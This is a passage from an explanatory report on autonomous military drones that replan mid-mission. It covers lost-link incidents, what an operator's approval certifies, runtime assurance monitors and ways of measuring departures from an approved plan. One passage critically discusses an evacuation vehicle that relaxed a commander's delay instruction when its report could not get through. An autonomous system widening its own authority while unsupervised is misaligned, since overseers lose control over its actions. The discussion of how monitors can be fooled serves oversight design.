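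Stored routes go out of date as well. MQ-9 crews call the lost-link route the "emergency mission", and under the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2MQ-9V3* (2023) they must check its status at least once an hour. When they fly home from beyond direct radio range, they must also delete each point on the route as they pass it. Otherwise, an aircraft that lost its link near home might fly back to a point it had already passed. Under the altitude rule that Fern and colleagues tested, the aircraft similarly went back to its old altitude after the link failed, although the scripted pilot had asked to change it early in each run.

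Even the meaning of a stored setting can change. ArduPilot's developers announced in *Failsafe updates for radio, GCS, and battery... plus new FS_OPTIONS parameter* (2019) that they had moved the option to continue a mission after losing the link. They urged anyone who relied on that option for flights beyond radio range to read the notice.

The three drones could run into several of these problems at once. Before launch, the planner stored a straight route home from Area B for Drone 2, and a longer route home from the crossing for Drone 3 that goes round the town in Zone Z. Suppose the swap exchanged the tasks but not the stored routes. Drone 2 is now at the crossing. Its battery rule assumes a straight flight home that uses 8% of the battery, so it triggers at 28% to leave the required 20% on landing. But the straight line from the crossing passes over the town, and going round would use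 14%, leaving only 14% on landing. Although each rule looked sensible when the operator approved it, the drone must now break the limit on Zone Z, break the limit on its battery, or land at once beside a crossing that the enemy may hold.

When the link is lost, the stored route may be an operator's only clue to where the vehicle is. In September 2017 a Predator crew lost contact within a minute of taking control. The aircraft should have flown the emergency mission that its pilot had entered. Radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched along the mission's route without success, and the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* records that nobody had found the wreckage or established why the link failed.

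### The Fire Scout that flew the wrong way

On 2 August 2010 the U.S. Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing over 3,000 pounds, at Patuxent River in Maryland. The helicopter was approved to fly a preprogrammed route over a nearby airfield, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. If the link failed, it was supposed to return immediately and land, as a Navy commander explained in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

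The link failed about 75 minutes after take-off, and the helicopter flew about 23 miles north-west, away from the base. It entered the restricted airspace around Washington, though CBS News reported that it was about 40 miles from the city. The operators regained control by moving to another ground station.

In a statement to FlightGlobal (2010), the Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its preprogrammed procedures. It restricted flights and wrote a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reported that a user's action had also contributed. The Navy's statements confirm the lost link, the wrong direction and the software fault, but the evidence for the user's role is weaker. The rule itself was sound, and even an operator who had studied it closely would have expected the helicopter to return.

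### The Global Hawk that taxied at 155 knots

On 6 December 1999, a Global Hawk had an accident at Edwards Air Force Base in California while following a contingency plan, although it had not lost its link. The crew had ordered an early return because of a temperature problem in its electronics bay, and this put the aircraft into contingency mode. Because of air traffic at Edwards, it had to use a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. It landed safely, but on the way off the runway it accelerated to 155 knots (about 180 miles an hour), failed to make a turn and ended up with its nose in the desert sand. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* (2000) reported damage of $5.3 million.

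The crew had approved a mission that included this branch, but did not know that it set a taxi speed of 155 knots. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, traces the speed to the planning software. Whenever two consecutive points on a route differed in altitude by more than a set amount, the software treated the aircraft as descending and entered 155 knots, a flying speed. Nobody had expected two points on the ground to differ by that much, but two points on this taxi route did.

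The aircraft therefore did exactly what its file contained, but the file differed from what the crew believed was in it. Col. James Heald, who led the investigation, said that known problems between two planning programs caused the excessive speed and that preflight checks had not caught it. *Innovative Development* adds that nobody had validated the taxi commands for that contingency. Planning a mission took weeks or months, and the staff were working on five or more at a time. Under that pressure, they could easily skip checking a branch that the aircraft would probably never fly.

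### The Golden Horde bombs that hit the fallback target

Golden Horde was a U.S. Air Force programme to make bombs cooperate after release. In its first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 dropped two modified Small Diameter Bombs. Planners had loaded them beforehand with rules of engagement and target priorities. The bombs could use only plays from an approved list, and they had a fail-safe location to strike if they found no better target.

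According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the bombs then established contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Their software checked the rules, ranked the jammer below other targets and chose the two highest-priority targets. Both bombs hit the fail-safe location instead, because the wrong software load had kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. The laboratory's commander, Brig. Gen. Heather Pringle, said in Defense News' *Air Force's Golden Horde swarming munitions program to get a second chance* (2021) that "the flight never changed". The test met nine of its 13 objectives.

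The radio link between the bombs worked, and the failure was inside each bomb. The fallback limited the damage because the bombs struck a place that people had chosen. But an observer who saw only the impacts could not have told that the software had selected other targets. AFRL dropped four bombs in a second test in February 2021 (AFRL, 2021), and Janes reported that the software fault was gone and that the bombs had hit multiple targets.

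### Drones that continue after jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given both sides a strong reason to build drones that keep operating without a link, but there is little public evidence about what those drones do.

In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones had enough onboard software to adjust their flight after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with their cameras, and detonate on impact. This secondhand account, from an article about Pentagon definitions, describes what the drones could do but does not include how many lost their signal or what those drones then did.

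The claim about Russia's V2U goes further and is less well supported. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition, a weapon that can circle while it looks for a target, and said Russia had deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine is a party to the war, and Just Security still used the word "reportedly" when describing this ability in 2026.

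It is easy to believe that a drone can continue along its route without a link, since free autopilot software has offered this for years. It is also plausible that a drone can continue to a target that a person selected, given what the Switchblade could do. The evidence is weakest for drones that select targets themselves after jamming, and outsiders have trouble settling such cases even years later. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

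## What does an approval certify once the vehicle adapts?

Whether the three drones are still flying the mission the operator approved depends on what the approval covered. The operator released the routes, times and tasks with one decision, which might have covered any of these:

- the exact plan on the screen
- the list of tasks, whichever drone does each one
- the approved limits, so that any plan within them is acceptable
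- the planner itself, as a trusted way of choosing what to do

These readings differ on whether the approval still covers what the drones do once they depart from the preview. In the table, "yes" means that it does.

| What the approval covers | Drone 1 starts two minutes late | Drones 2 and 3 swap tasks | The drones drop Area B | Drone 2 flies over Zone Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact plan | No | No | No | No |
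| Task list | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approved limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner | Yes | Only if its tests covered such swaps | Only if its tests covered dropped tasks | No, a sound planner would never choose this |

If an approval covered only the exact plan, a two-minute delay would void it. The Perseverance rover, which recomputes its schedule about 16 times a Martian day, would need its operators' permission each time.

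The task list permits the swap, but it would also permit a flight over the town. Three drones that never left the ground would stay within all the limits without completing any task, so an operator needs both the list and the limits. Neither specifies which drone goes where, so even together they leave open where the armed drone will go.

### A simple notation

Let π0 be the previewed plan and w the conditions that the vehicles meet, including the wind, the radars, the jamming and the state of the batteries. The planner responds to those conditions, so the vehicles carry out the plan π(w). Let C be the set of all plans within the approved limits.

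If the approval covers only the exact plan, it certifies the mission when

π(w) = π0

If it covers the limits, it certifies the mission when

π(w) is in C, for every w the operator relied on

In the drone example, w includes a new radar and a jammed link. The executed plan differs from π0 because Drones 2 and 3 swapped places, but it is still in C.

The words "for every w the operator relied on" matter. If the operator had assumed that there would be no new radars, the swap would still have landed in C, but the operator would have had no assurance of that beforehand.

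Planning researchers have studied a closely related condition. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) separates events that a planner can schedule from events that it cannot, such as the end of a task whose length depends on the outside world. A plan can have weak, strong or dynamic controllability, depending on what the planner must know about the events it cannot schedule.

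Suppose Drone 1's search of Area A takes between 10 and 20 minutes, and Drone 2 must arrive within the five minutes after it ends. No single arrival time suits both a 10-minute and a 20-minute search, so the plan is not strongly controllable. But it is dynamically controllable, because Drone 2 can circle nearby and set off when Drone 1 reports that it has finished, however long the search takes.

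If Drone 2 has to wait eight minutes' flight away, it must leave before the search ends, without knowing when that will be. The plan is weakly controllable because each possible search length has a departure time that works, but the drone must choose its time before it knows the length. Jamming can cause the same problem in the better plan by blocking Drone 1's report.

An operator who approves limits needs the dynamic kind, in which the vehicles can stay within C using only what they know at each moment. *A game-theoretic approach to timeline-based planning with uncertainty* (2018) points out that a valid flexible plan, one with some slack in it, may still be impossible to execute in some scenarios. The planning system PLATINUm therefore produces a flexible plan first and then checks whether a strategy exists for carrying it out whatever happens.

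### What approving the limits takes for granted

An approval of limits depends first on the limits being complete. The swap breaks none of the operator's three limits, but the operator might well have refused to send an armed drone over Area B. People there may react differently to an armed drone, a crash could leave a missile on the ground, and the crossing would no longer have an armed drone watching it.

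The operator could have added a rule that Drone 3 must stay away from Area B, but the preview showed Drone 3 at the crossing, so there was no obvious reason to think of one. A preview helps an operator spot problems in the plan it shows, but it is much less useful for finding rules that other plans would need.

According to *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), engineered systems often fail even when the code has no programming mistakes, because it is hard to specify every requirement correctly, completely and without contradictions. Such a system behaves well until something unforeseen happens.

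The approval also depends on real conditions resembling the tested ones. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) lists stalls, faulty sensors and hostile interference among the things that can invalidate a planner's assumptions. In a contested environment, the enemy can partly choose the conditions the vehicle faces and will look for ones that nobody tested.

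Finally, the vehicles have to sense those conditions correctly. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes a program that checks whether an aircraft is still inside a permitted four-cornered area. Its inputs are the latitude, longitude, height, speed and accuracy that the GPS receiver reports. If an enemy feeds the receiver false signals, the program can calculate correctly and still report that the aircraft is inside the area when it is outside. π(w) would then be in C on paper even if the aircraft was over the town.

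### Runtime assurance

Engineers can add a second, much simpler program that checks the vehicle's behaviour during the mission and intervenes before it crosses a limit, so operators don't have to trust the planner to respect the limits. This approach is called runtime assurance.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The aircraft's collision-avoidance software then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

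In that case the software overrode a human pilot, but it can override a planner in the same way. The standards body ASTM sets out the parts in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021):

1. An input manager checks the incoming data for errors and inconsistencies.
2. A safety monitor compares the vehicle's behaviour with a threshold.
3. If the vehicle passes the threshold, a switch disconnects the complex software and connects a recovery function, such as a climb or a turn away.
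4. The monitor can hand control back once the complex software is behaving acceptably again.

The threshold lies inside the real limit, which leaves time to recover. Designers also have to avoid too many false alarms and rapid switching back and forth.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The aircraft runs a complex controller for everyday performance and a second one, based on the simpler control laws of the older 747, that keeps it within the range of flight the older design allowed.

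The monitor works regardless of how the planner makes its choices, so engineers can verify the small monitor thoroughly and then change the planner without repeating that work. The limits an operator approves can therefore hold even if the planner is faulty.

### Stepping in early enough

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between obeying a limit now and being able to keep obeying it. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit it yet, but can no longer stop in time. The monitor has to act while the vehicle can still stop.

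For a drone flying straight at Zone Z, the distance it needs is

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

A hypothetical drone that flies at 20 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second every second needs 20² ÷ (2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 400 metres. A monitor that waited for the drone to reach the boundary would always act too late to keep it from crossing.

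The calculation depends on an accurate braking figure. If a tailwind cuts braking from 2 to 1.6, the drone needs 125 metres to stop. A monitor that acted 100 metres from Zone Z would then leave the drone 25 metres inside it, even though the monitor had worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when the real vehicle differs significantly from its model. Designers can allow for a range of disturbances, but then the vehicle turns away sooner and gives up some usable space.

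Batteries work the same way. Drone 2's outdated rule sends it home from the crossing when its battery reaches 28%. The route around the town uses 14%, so the drone has to leave by 34% to land with 20%. At 30%, it is within every limit but can no longer get home without breaking one.

Switching to a backup also helps only if the backup is safe. A small helicopter can hover and an aeroplane can circle, but either may be a poor choice within range of enemy guns. ASTM's standard defines the protected area as the conditions in which the monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. The standard offers no assurance outside those conditions.

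### Which limits can a monitor check?

A monitor works best when engineers can write the limit as a comparison between numbers that the vehicle measures. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a wingman that must stay 30 metres from the lead aircraft and a spacecraft that must not run out of fuel. The three drones' limits divide up as follows, with two more added for comparison.

| Limit | What the monitor uses | Can it check? |
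|---|---|---|
| Stay out of Zone Z | Position, speed, braking | Yes, if the position is right |
| Land with at least 20% battery | Charge, energy needed to get home | Yes, with a margin for wind |
| Reach the crossing by a set time | Clock, distance, speed | Yes |
| No strike without consent | A record of the operator's consent | Yes, but not whether the consent is still sound |
| Strike only the intended target | No measurement settles this | No |

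The last row is an inference from how monitors work. ASTM's standard requires the monitor to use trustworthy data and designers to set the bounds in advance. A monitor can check that a missile is aimed within 50 metres of a point the operator marked, and that the operator marked it less than ten minutes ago. Those checks are useful, but they would not detect that a different truck had parked on that point, or that the same truck was now carrying wounded people.

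Designers could add image-recognition software to compare the truck with an earlier picture. That might catch some mistakes, but it would replace a simple, verified check with the kind of complex software that the monitor was supposed to guard against. It would also compare only appearances, while the operator may have chosen the truck because of who was in it.

Engineers have to remember to include even the limits that are easy to measure. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty orders that made it skip checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste its fuel budget. They tested each type of monitor in 108 runs. The monitors that checked only for driving dangers, such as collisions, detected none of the faulty orders, and the car completed its mission in 40% to 48% of runs, compared with 44% with no monitor.

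Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicted whether the car could still finish its mission if it followed the order, and rejected the order if not. Success rose to 73%, and the share of runs that entered a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. A simpler monitor that checked only whether the car was currently following the mission rules caught 41% of the faults, but success stayed at 44% because it often acted too late. These results come from a driving simulator with faults that the researchers designed, so the percentages are weak evidence about drones. They do show that a vehicle can be safe to be near while it fails its mission, and that even a monitor built to prevent mission failures let about a quarter of the missions fail.

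The monitor can itself contain mistakes, a problem Hobbs and colleagues sum up as "who checks the checker?" *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors that flew on drones from NASA's Langley Research Center and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. Engineers working with Langley proved mathematically that the monitors' code matched its specification, and used randomised tests to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. However, the proof doesn't show that the specification contains the right limits.

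Hobbs and colleagues also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for a cyberattack. A planner that trades tasks among armed drones is complex and hard to test exhaustively, so the case for a runtime monitor is strong.

### What it takes to certify a planner

Approving the planner itself is the most demanding option. The operator accepts whatever the planner chooses, including choices that the limits don't cover, so somebody has to show in advance that it chooses well. Perseverance's test campaign is one of the best-documented examples of how this is done.

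Parjan and Gaines report that the first release of the rover's planner met 154 requirements through 32 verification activities, each a group of related tests. The engineers worked in stages:

1. They turned the goals for the software into specific requirements and kept a table matching each requirement to its tests.
2. They wrote the tests and tried them out on a quick, simple simulator.
3. They ran the final tests on a detailed simulator with the real flight software, which ran six times faster than real time. Some tests needed the rover's type of computer or a nearly identical rover on Earth.
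4. An engineer searched the results for anything unexplained, and the leaders of the campaign reviewed the evidence before they counted a requirement as met.

In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. The engineer made A fail. The planner correctly removed C from the schedule and still ran two later activities that did not need C.

Another test covered an activity that could run only if a second activity had not been scheduled, but the second activity did not exist. The condition is literally true, since nobody can schedule an activity that doesn't exist, but the software was required to treat it as false. Few people would think of that case by looking at a preview.

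The team found and resolved 57 anomalies during the campaign. It fixed some in the software and reran the tests. For others it settled on a workaround, such as a new rule for the rover's operators. The certification therefore depends partly on operators following such rules, and an operator who doesn't know them is relying on a different system from the one that passed.

Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, give a slightly different count for the campaign, 182 test cases in 35 activities. They explain that the team could not test every outcome because the rover recomputes its schedule between 5 and 55 times a Martian day, and every new schedule can lead to different ones later. The team tested individual abilities, such as managing energy or handling a failed activity, and then replayed real plans from the rover's earlier days with the planner in control.

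In the notation above, the engineers picked a limited number of conditions w and checked that π(w) was acceptable for each. How much those checks show about other conditions depends on how well the engineers picked. They had about 500 Martian days of real plans, temperatures and activity lengths to draw on, so they dropped a formal programme of tests with randomly varied conditions. Reich and Chien say those tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing. Even with this evidence, the team ran three short trials on Mars in mid-2023 before the planner took over that October.

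A military planner would seldom have such a record to draw on, and new jamming methods could make last year's conditions a poor guide.

Tests are also limited by the requirements they check. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). A drone planner that treats armed and unarmed drones alike could pass every test of the battery limit and Zone Z, even if operators didn't want the two treated alike. The planner's certificate would cover the swap only if the testers had asked operators whether they wanted this and they had said yes.

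### The case for binding previews

Some people would avoid these difficulties by making the preview binding, so that the vehicles must either do what it showed or ask for approval again. The main argument for this is that π0 is the only plan the operator examined. Other people may have relied on it too. For example, soldiers near Area B who were told to expect an unarmed drone have planned around that.

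Crewed aviation has a rule of this kind. The U.S. regulation *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* prohibits pilots from deviating from an air traffic control clearance without an amended one, except in an emergency or when a collision-avoidance system orders a manoeuvre. Under FAA's *Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities*, a pilot who must deviate should tell the controller as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance. It seems odd to give a drone more freedom than a trained pilot.

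The best reply is that following the preview exactly can break the limits. Suppose the preview showed Drone 1 landing with 24% of its battery, but a headwind then drains an extra 6 points. If the drone keeps to the approved route in π0, it lands with 18%, below the 20% limit in C. The radar creates a similar problem, since the approved route to Area B now leads past it.

The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks. A clearance typically fixes a route and an altitude and leaves much of the flying to the pilot. The pilot can usually call the controller, whereas the three drones cannot reach their operator. The exception for emergencies relies on a person to recognise the emergency.

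### The case for latitude

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend the Army's style of mission command to machines. They argue that it makes little sense to build autonomous systems and then restrict them until the autonomy is of little use. They would shape a vehicle's choices through constraints and preferences that reflect the ones a commander works under, rather than try to predict everything it will do.

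Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the advance care directives that patients write for their doctors. A commander would decide beforehand which actions a system may take in which circumstances. This has some appeal for a vehicle that loses its communications link, because the commander makes the decision while there is time to think, and the vehicle does not need to ask for instructions.

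But a vehicle can stay within its constraints for reasons nobody chose. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant. The soldiers might think it has grown attached to the sergeant, when the cause is a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data. They call the example benign, which it would be in a barracks, but in the field an enemy who noticed the habit could find the sergeant by watching the vehicle.

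The story about the evacuation vehicle raises a more serious problem. When its message about the detour didn't get through, the vehicle gave itself more freedom and relaxed the commander's instruction about delays of more than 5%. Its authority grew when nobody could supervise it. If a vehicle may do that with any condition, C has no fixed boundary, and approving the limits certifies very little.

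Supporters of latitude can fairly answer that the 5% figure required a report but did not ban longer routes. This suggests that commanders should mark which conditions a vehicle may set aside when it is out of contact, and that the vehicle should treat all the others as fixed, even if the mission fails as a result.

### Choosing what to bind

The two positions differ only on how large C should be. If C contains only one plan, π0, then approving the limits is the same as approving the exact plan. The operator shrinks C by adding limits and enlarges it by dropping them.

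Civil drone operators already share their flight intentions without giving an exact path. NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* describes operators sharing volumes of airspace, each with a time attached, that contain their intended flights. Other operators can plan around those volumes. ASTM's standard *F3548-21* (2021) covers how well flights conform to these declared intentions and what other users should know when a flight does not conform.

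The drones' operator could do much the same by making only one part of the preview binding, that Drone 3 stays at Crossing C, and leaving the times and routes free to change within the limits. On the invented auction scores, this would lower the total by 30 points, but the operator would know where the armed drone is. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the mission, and the operator would make that decision.

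This still leaves open how to treat features that the operator forgets to mention. Under a binding preview, the vehicles may change only what the operator has freed, whereas under latitude they may change anything the operator has not forbidden. An oversight under a binding preview delays the mission and perhaps makes it fail, but under latitude it can put a weapon somewhere that nobody considered. Latitude seems the better default for routes and times, because surprises there are usually tolerable. For weapons, the binding default is easier to defend, although an operator who chooses it should expect some missions to fail because of jamming.

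## How is a departure from the plan detected and measured?

Suppose the operator had made one part of the preview binding, that Drone 3 stays at Crossing C. Software can detect when Drone 3 leaves, and distinguish that from wobbling in the wind, by comparing the approved plan with what the vehicles are doing. It can compare the actions, the positions and times, how close the vehicles are to a limit, or the reasons for choosing the plan. An event that looks serious on one of these measures may not show up on another.

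### Counting changed actions

Plan distance is the number of actions found in one plan but not the other. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, proposed it for judging how much a new plan disturbs an old one:

plan distance = actions only in the old plan + actions only in the new plan

Each of the three drones has three actions, nine in all.

| Drone | Approved actions | Actions after the swap |
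|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | Fly to Area A, search it, return to base | The same |
| Drone 2 | Fly to Area B, search it, return to base | Fly to Crossing C, watch it, return to base |
| Drone 3 (armed) | Fly to Crossing C, watch it, return to base | Fly to Area B, search it, return to base |

The swap removes four actions and adds four, so the plan distance is 8, although the drones have broken no limit. Suppose instead that a crosswind pushes Drone 2 off its route and 300 metres into Zone Z. The plan distance is 0 because none of its planned actions has changed, even though the drone is over the town.

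The score also depends on how engineers describe the actions. If they had written "return from Area B" instead of "return to base", the swap would score 12. If they had left out which drone does what, it would score 0, because both plans contain the same flights and tasks.

Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, object that this kind of score counts sending a different truck down the same road as just as big a change as sending a boat. Similarly, two identical unarmed drones that traded tasks would score 8, the same as the swap that puts a missile over Area B. Goldman and colleagues prefer a measure based on file compression, which treats two plans as similar if compressing them together saves a lot of space. It correctly rates a change of truck as a small change. But because "Drone 2" and "Drone 3" are also nearly the same text, it might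 rate the armed swap as small too, unless the plan mentions the weapon.

Plan distance also ignores the order of actions. A plan to identify a truck and then strike it has a distance of 0 from a plan to strike the truck and then identify it. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, account for order by finding the longest series of actions that both plans share in the same order. They count the actions in both plans that fall outside that series and divide by the total number of actions in the two plans. The two truck plans score (1 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 0.5.

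Patrón and Birch also compare the situations the two plans should produce, and combine this with the comparison of actions into one similarity score. If we list the plans drone by drone, the swap gives a difference of 8 ÷ 18 = 0.44 on actions. The difference on outcomes is 0, since either plan leaves both areas searched and the crossing watched. With equal weights, the plans are 78% alike. That figure is more informative than a plain count, but an operator could read it and still not know where the armed drone was.

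### Repair keeps plans closer to the original

Fox and colleagues wanted a measure of this kind because they thought a new plan should stay close to the one it replaces. They compared repairing a plan with planning from scratch after the situation or the goals had changed. Their repair method changed less of the plan and found new plans more efficiently.

Goldman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on more than 700 problems in three standard test domains, one of which involves planetary rovers. They disrupted the plans partway through, because the earlier experiments had changed only the starting situation. This is closer to the case of a radar that interrupts the plan of three drones in flight. Repaired plans again stayed closer to the originals. Repair was also faster with their own planner, but with the planner that Fox and colleagues had used, it was clearly faster in only one domain.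 In the other two, both methods typically finished in a few hundredths of a second, so there was little time to save.

A planner can use plan distance to decide whether a better plan is worth the disruption. With the invented auction scores, the swap gains 30 points and changes eight actions, so a penalty of more than 30 ÷ 8 = 3.75 points per changed action would keep the armed drone at the crossing. This penalty would discourage harmless swaps just as strongly, whereas a penalty for moving the weapon would not.

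### Distance and delay

Another approach is to compare where a vehicle is with where the plan says it should be at that moment. Engineers often measure separately how far the vehicle is to the side of its route and how far it is ahead or behind along it. If Drone 1 starts two minutes late and flies at 20 metres per second, it is 2,400 metres behind its planned position but may still be on its route.

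This measure detects the drift into Zone Z, which plan distance does not, but it does not show how much the drift matters. Drone 2 is 300 metres off its route whether the wind has pushed it over the town or over empty fields, and Drone 1's harmless delay produces a number eight times as large.

Departures also need to be measured against the right plan. After the swap, Drone 3 is far from where the operator expects it, but its autopilot steers by the latest route, and the drone is following that route to Area B precisely. A ground station that displayed the autopilot's own error figure would show Drone 3 on course. Vehicles that replan need to keep a copy of the plan the operator approved and measure against that as well.

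### The margin to a limit

A margin is the room a vehicle has left before it breaks an approved limit. The predicted margin is usually more useful than the current one. Drone 2 is at the crossing with 30% of its battery, and the limit is 20%, so its current margin is 10 points. It needs 14 points to get home, so its predicted margin is −4 points.

Margins come in different units, but converting them to time makes them comparable. Suppose a drone is 250 metres from Zone Z, flying straight at it at 20 metres per second, and needs 100 metres to stop. It has 150 metres to spare, or 7.5 seconds. If its battery margin is 3 points and falling by 1 point a minute, that margin will run out in three minutes, so the zone is more urgent.

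Runtime assurance relies on this measure when it takes control away from a planner. It can give warning while a vehicle is still following the plan exactly, such as when a headwind drains its battery. But it covers only the limits somebody wrote, so it does not detect the armed drone heading for Area B.

### Checking whether the reasons still hold

A plan can become bad while every vehicle is still following it. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) describes a way to detect this. Its planner labels each step with the conditions under which the rest of the plan will still work. It also keeps the alternatives it rejected, with formulas for recalculating how good each one would be.

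When something unexpected happens, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that involve it. In one example, a buyer plans to drive to Market 1 because the trip is cheaper, although the goods cost less at Market 2. A price change at a third market has no effect on the plan. If the buyer suddenly needs more goods, Market 2 may become the better choice, and the monitor can detect this without replanning the whole trip.

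The drones' auction can supply the same kind of condition. Before the radar appeared, the approved plan scored 90 + 85 + 65 = 240 and the swap scored 220. The approved plan therefore scores higher as long as Drone 2's bid for Area B, originally 85, stays above 65. A headwind that cut the bid to 75 would not matter, but the radar cuts it to 35, so the monitor can raise an alarm before any drone has changed course.

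Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on 2,574 cases from a problem about buying goods at several markets. In each case they changed one fact, for example by raising or lowering a number by up to half. The monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best one in 1,785 cases and found that the plan would no longer work in 105. In the other 684, an alternative now seemed better, so the monitor signaled a need to replan. On average, checking was about 209 times as fast as replanning, although it was slower in eight cases.

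The monitor can check only the conditions the planner used to choose the plan, and these may not include the operator's reasons for the mission. For example, an operator might send an armed drone to a crossing to protect a convoy, which then turns back. If the planner was given only the goal of watching the crossing, all of its conditions still hold, and the monitor detects no problem.

The four measures respond quite differently to the same events:

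| Event | Plan distance | Position and time | Margin | Planner's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones 2 and 3 swap tasks after the radar appears | 8 | Far from the approved routes | No limit close | The approved plan is no longer the best |
| Drone 2 drifts 300 metres into Zone Z | 0 | 300 metres | Limit broken | Usually still hold |
| A headwind drains Drone 1's battery, but it keeps to its schedule | 0 | 0 | Shrinking | Fail only if they include the battery |
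| The convoy turns back | 0 | 0 | Unchanged | Still hold, if the planner never knew about the convoy |

None of the four detects the convoy. Only the operator's side can know about it, which is a reason to tell the planner the purpose of a task when the software can use that information.

### Keeping to the schedule by dropping visits

Improving one measure can make another worse. For example, in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration* (July 2026), Mondal, Russo and colleagues paired a small drone with a ground vehicle that carries its charging pad. The drone visits a list of places and then meets the ground vehicle at a point on the road to recharge. If the drone runs late, its battery may die before they meet.

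The drone could fly for 100 seconds, and the software allowed it to plan on using 90. Whenever an action ran past its expected end time, the software went through these steps:

1. It checked whether both vehicles could still reach the planned meeting point in time. If so, it left the plan alone.
2. If not, it removed visits from the end of the drone's list until the vehicles could meet at some point on the road.
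3. If that failed, it raised the allowance from 90 seconds to 95 and tried again.
4. If that failed too, the drone landed where it was and the ground vehicle drove to it.

Mondal and colleagues tested replanning in simulation with wind gusts, GPS errors and a drone that flew 15% slower than the planner assumed. Among the riskiest sorties, those planned to last more than 80 seconds, planned and actual durations differed by 14.3% on average without replanning, and 83% of the sorties lasted longer than 90 seconds. With replanning, the average difference fell to 1.43%, and 20% lasted longer than 90 seconds.

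With a 14.3% overrun, a sortie planned for 88 seconds would last about 101 seconds, which is longer than the battery lasts. With a 1.43% overrun, it would last about 89 seconds.

In one 88-second sortie, the drone stayed close to its planned duration by skipping two visits and landing somewhere other than planned. The software dropped one visit and moved the meeting point after the first leg ran late, then dropped another visit after the second leg also ran late. Each dropped visit adds 1 to the plan distance and the new landing point adds 2, but the study's measures don't include these changes.

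So replanning can bring a mission closer to some parts of the approved plan and further from others. Whether this is a good trade depends on which visits the drone gives up, and the software drops them from the end of the list, regardless of importance. In the field trials, the planner made a new plan for the remaining places at each meeting, so a skipped visit may only be late. The operator would still want to know that the place had gone unvisited in the meantime.

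The field trials took place in moderate wind on a grassy plot 50 metres square, and the drone's timing closely matched its plan. The replanning figures come only from the simulation. Mondal and colleagues note that their system depends on precise satellite positioning and would need other ways to navigate in a contested environment.

### Conformance in civil drone traffic

Civil drone traffic systems have a formal procedure for comparing a drone's position and time with its plan. Under the ASTM F3548 standard, an operator declares the volumes of airspace the drone will use and when it will use them. Once the system accepts the declaration, the operator activates it to fly. If the drone leaves its declared volume, or is there at the wrong time, the flight becomes nonconforming. If the operator cannot return the drone to its plan, the flight becomes contingent, and the operators of other drones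 need to know where it might go.

A test report from InterUSS, a project that tests drone traffic software, includes a check that no one can create a flight as nonconforming or contingent. The tests begin with an accepted flight. Both labels therefore describe a change from what an operator declared earlier. A military departure is likewise a change from an earlier plan.

The standard also covers an operator's record across many flights, which ASTM International (2022) calls aggregate conformance. A single flight may leave its volume through bad luck, but an operator whose flights often do so is probably declaring volumes that are too small. The FAA's *UFT Final Report*, on a field test of the standard, reports that several elements were tested successfully but that aggregate monitoring needed more work.

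In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires an authorisation for each flight in U-space, the airspace that member states set aside for drones using digital traffic services. According to the text that Lexaris reproduces, the operator must also ask to activate the authorisation when ready to take off, and must then stay within the authorisation's "deviation thresholds", which limit how far the drone may stray.

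According to Imibo's *Regulation 2021/664 U-space Regulatory Framework*, each member state decides, based on a risk assessment, whether to require a service that lets operators check their own conformance. Military flights are outside the regulation, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex.

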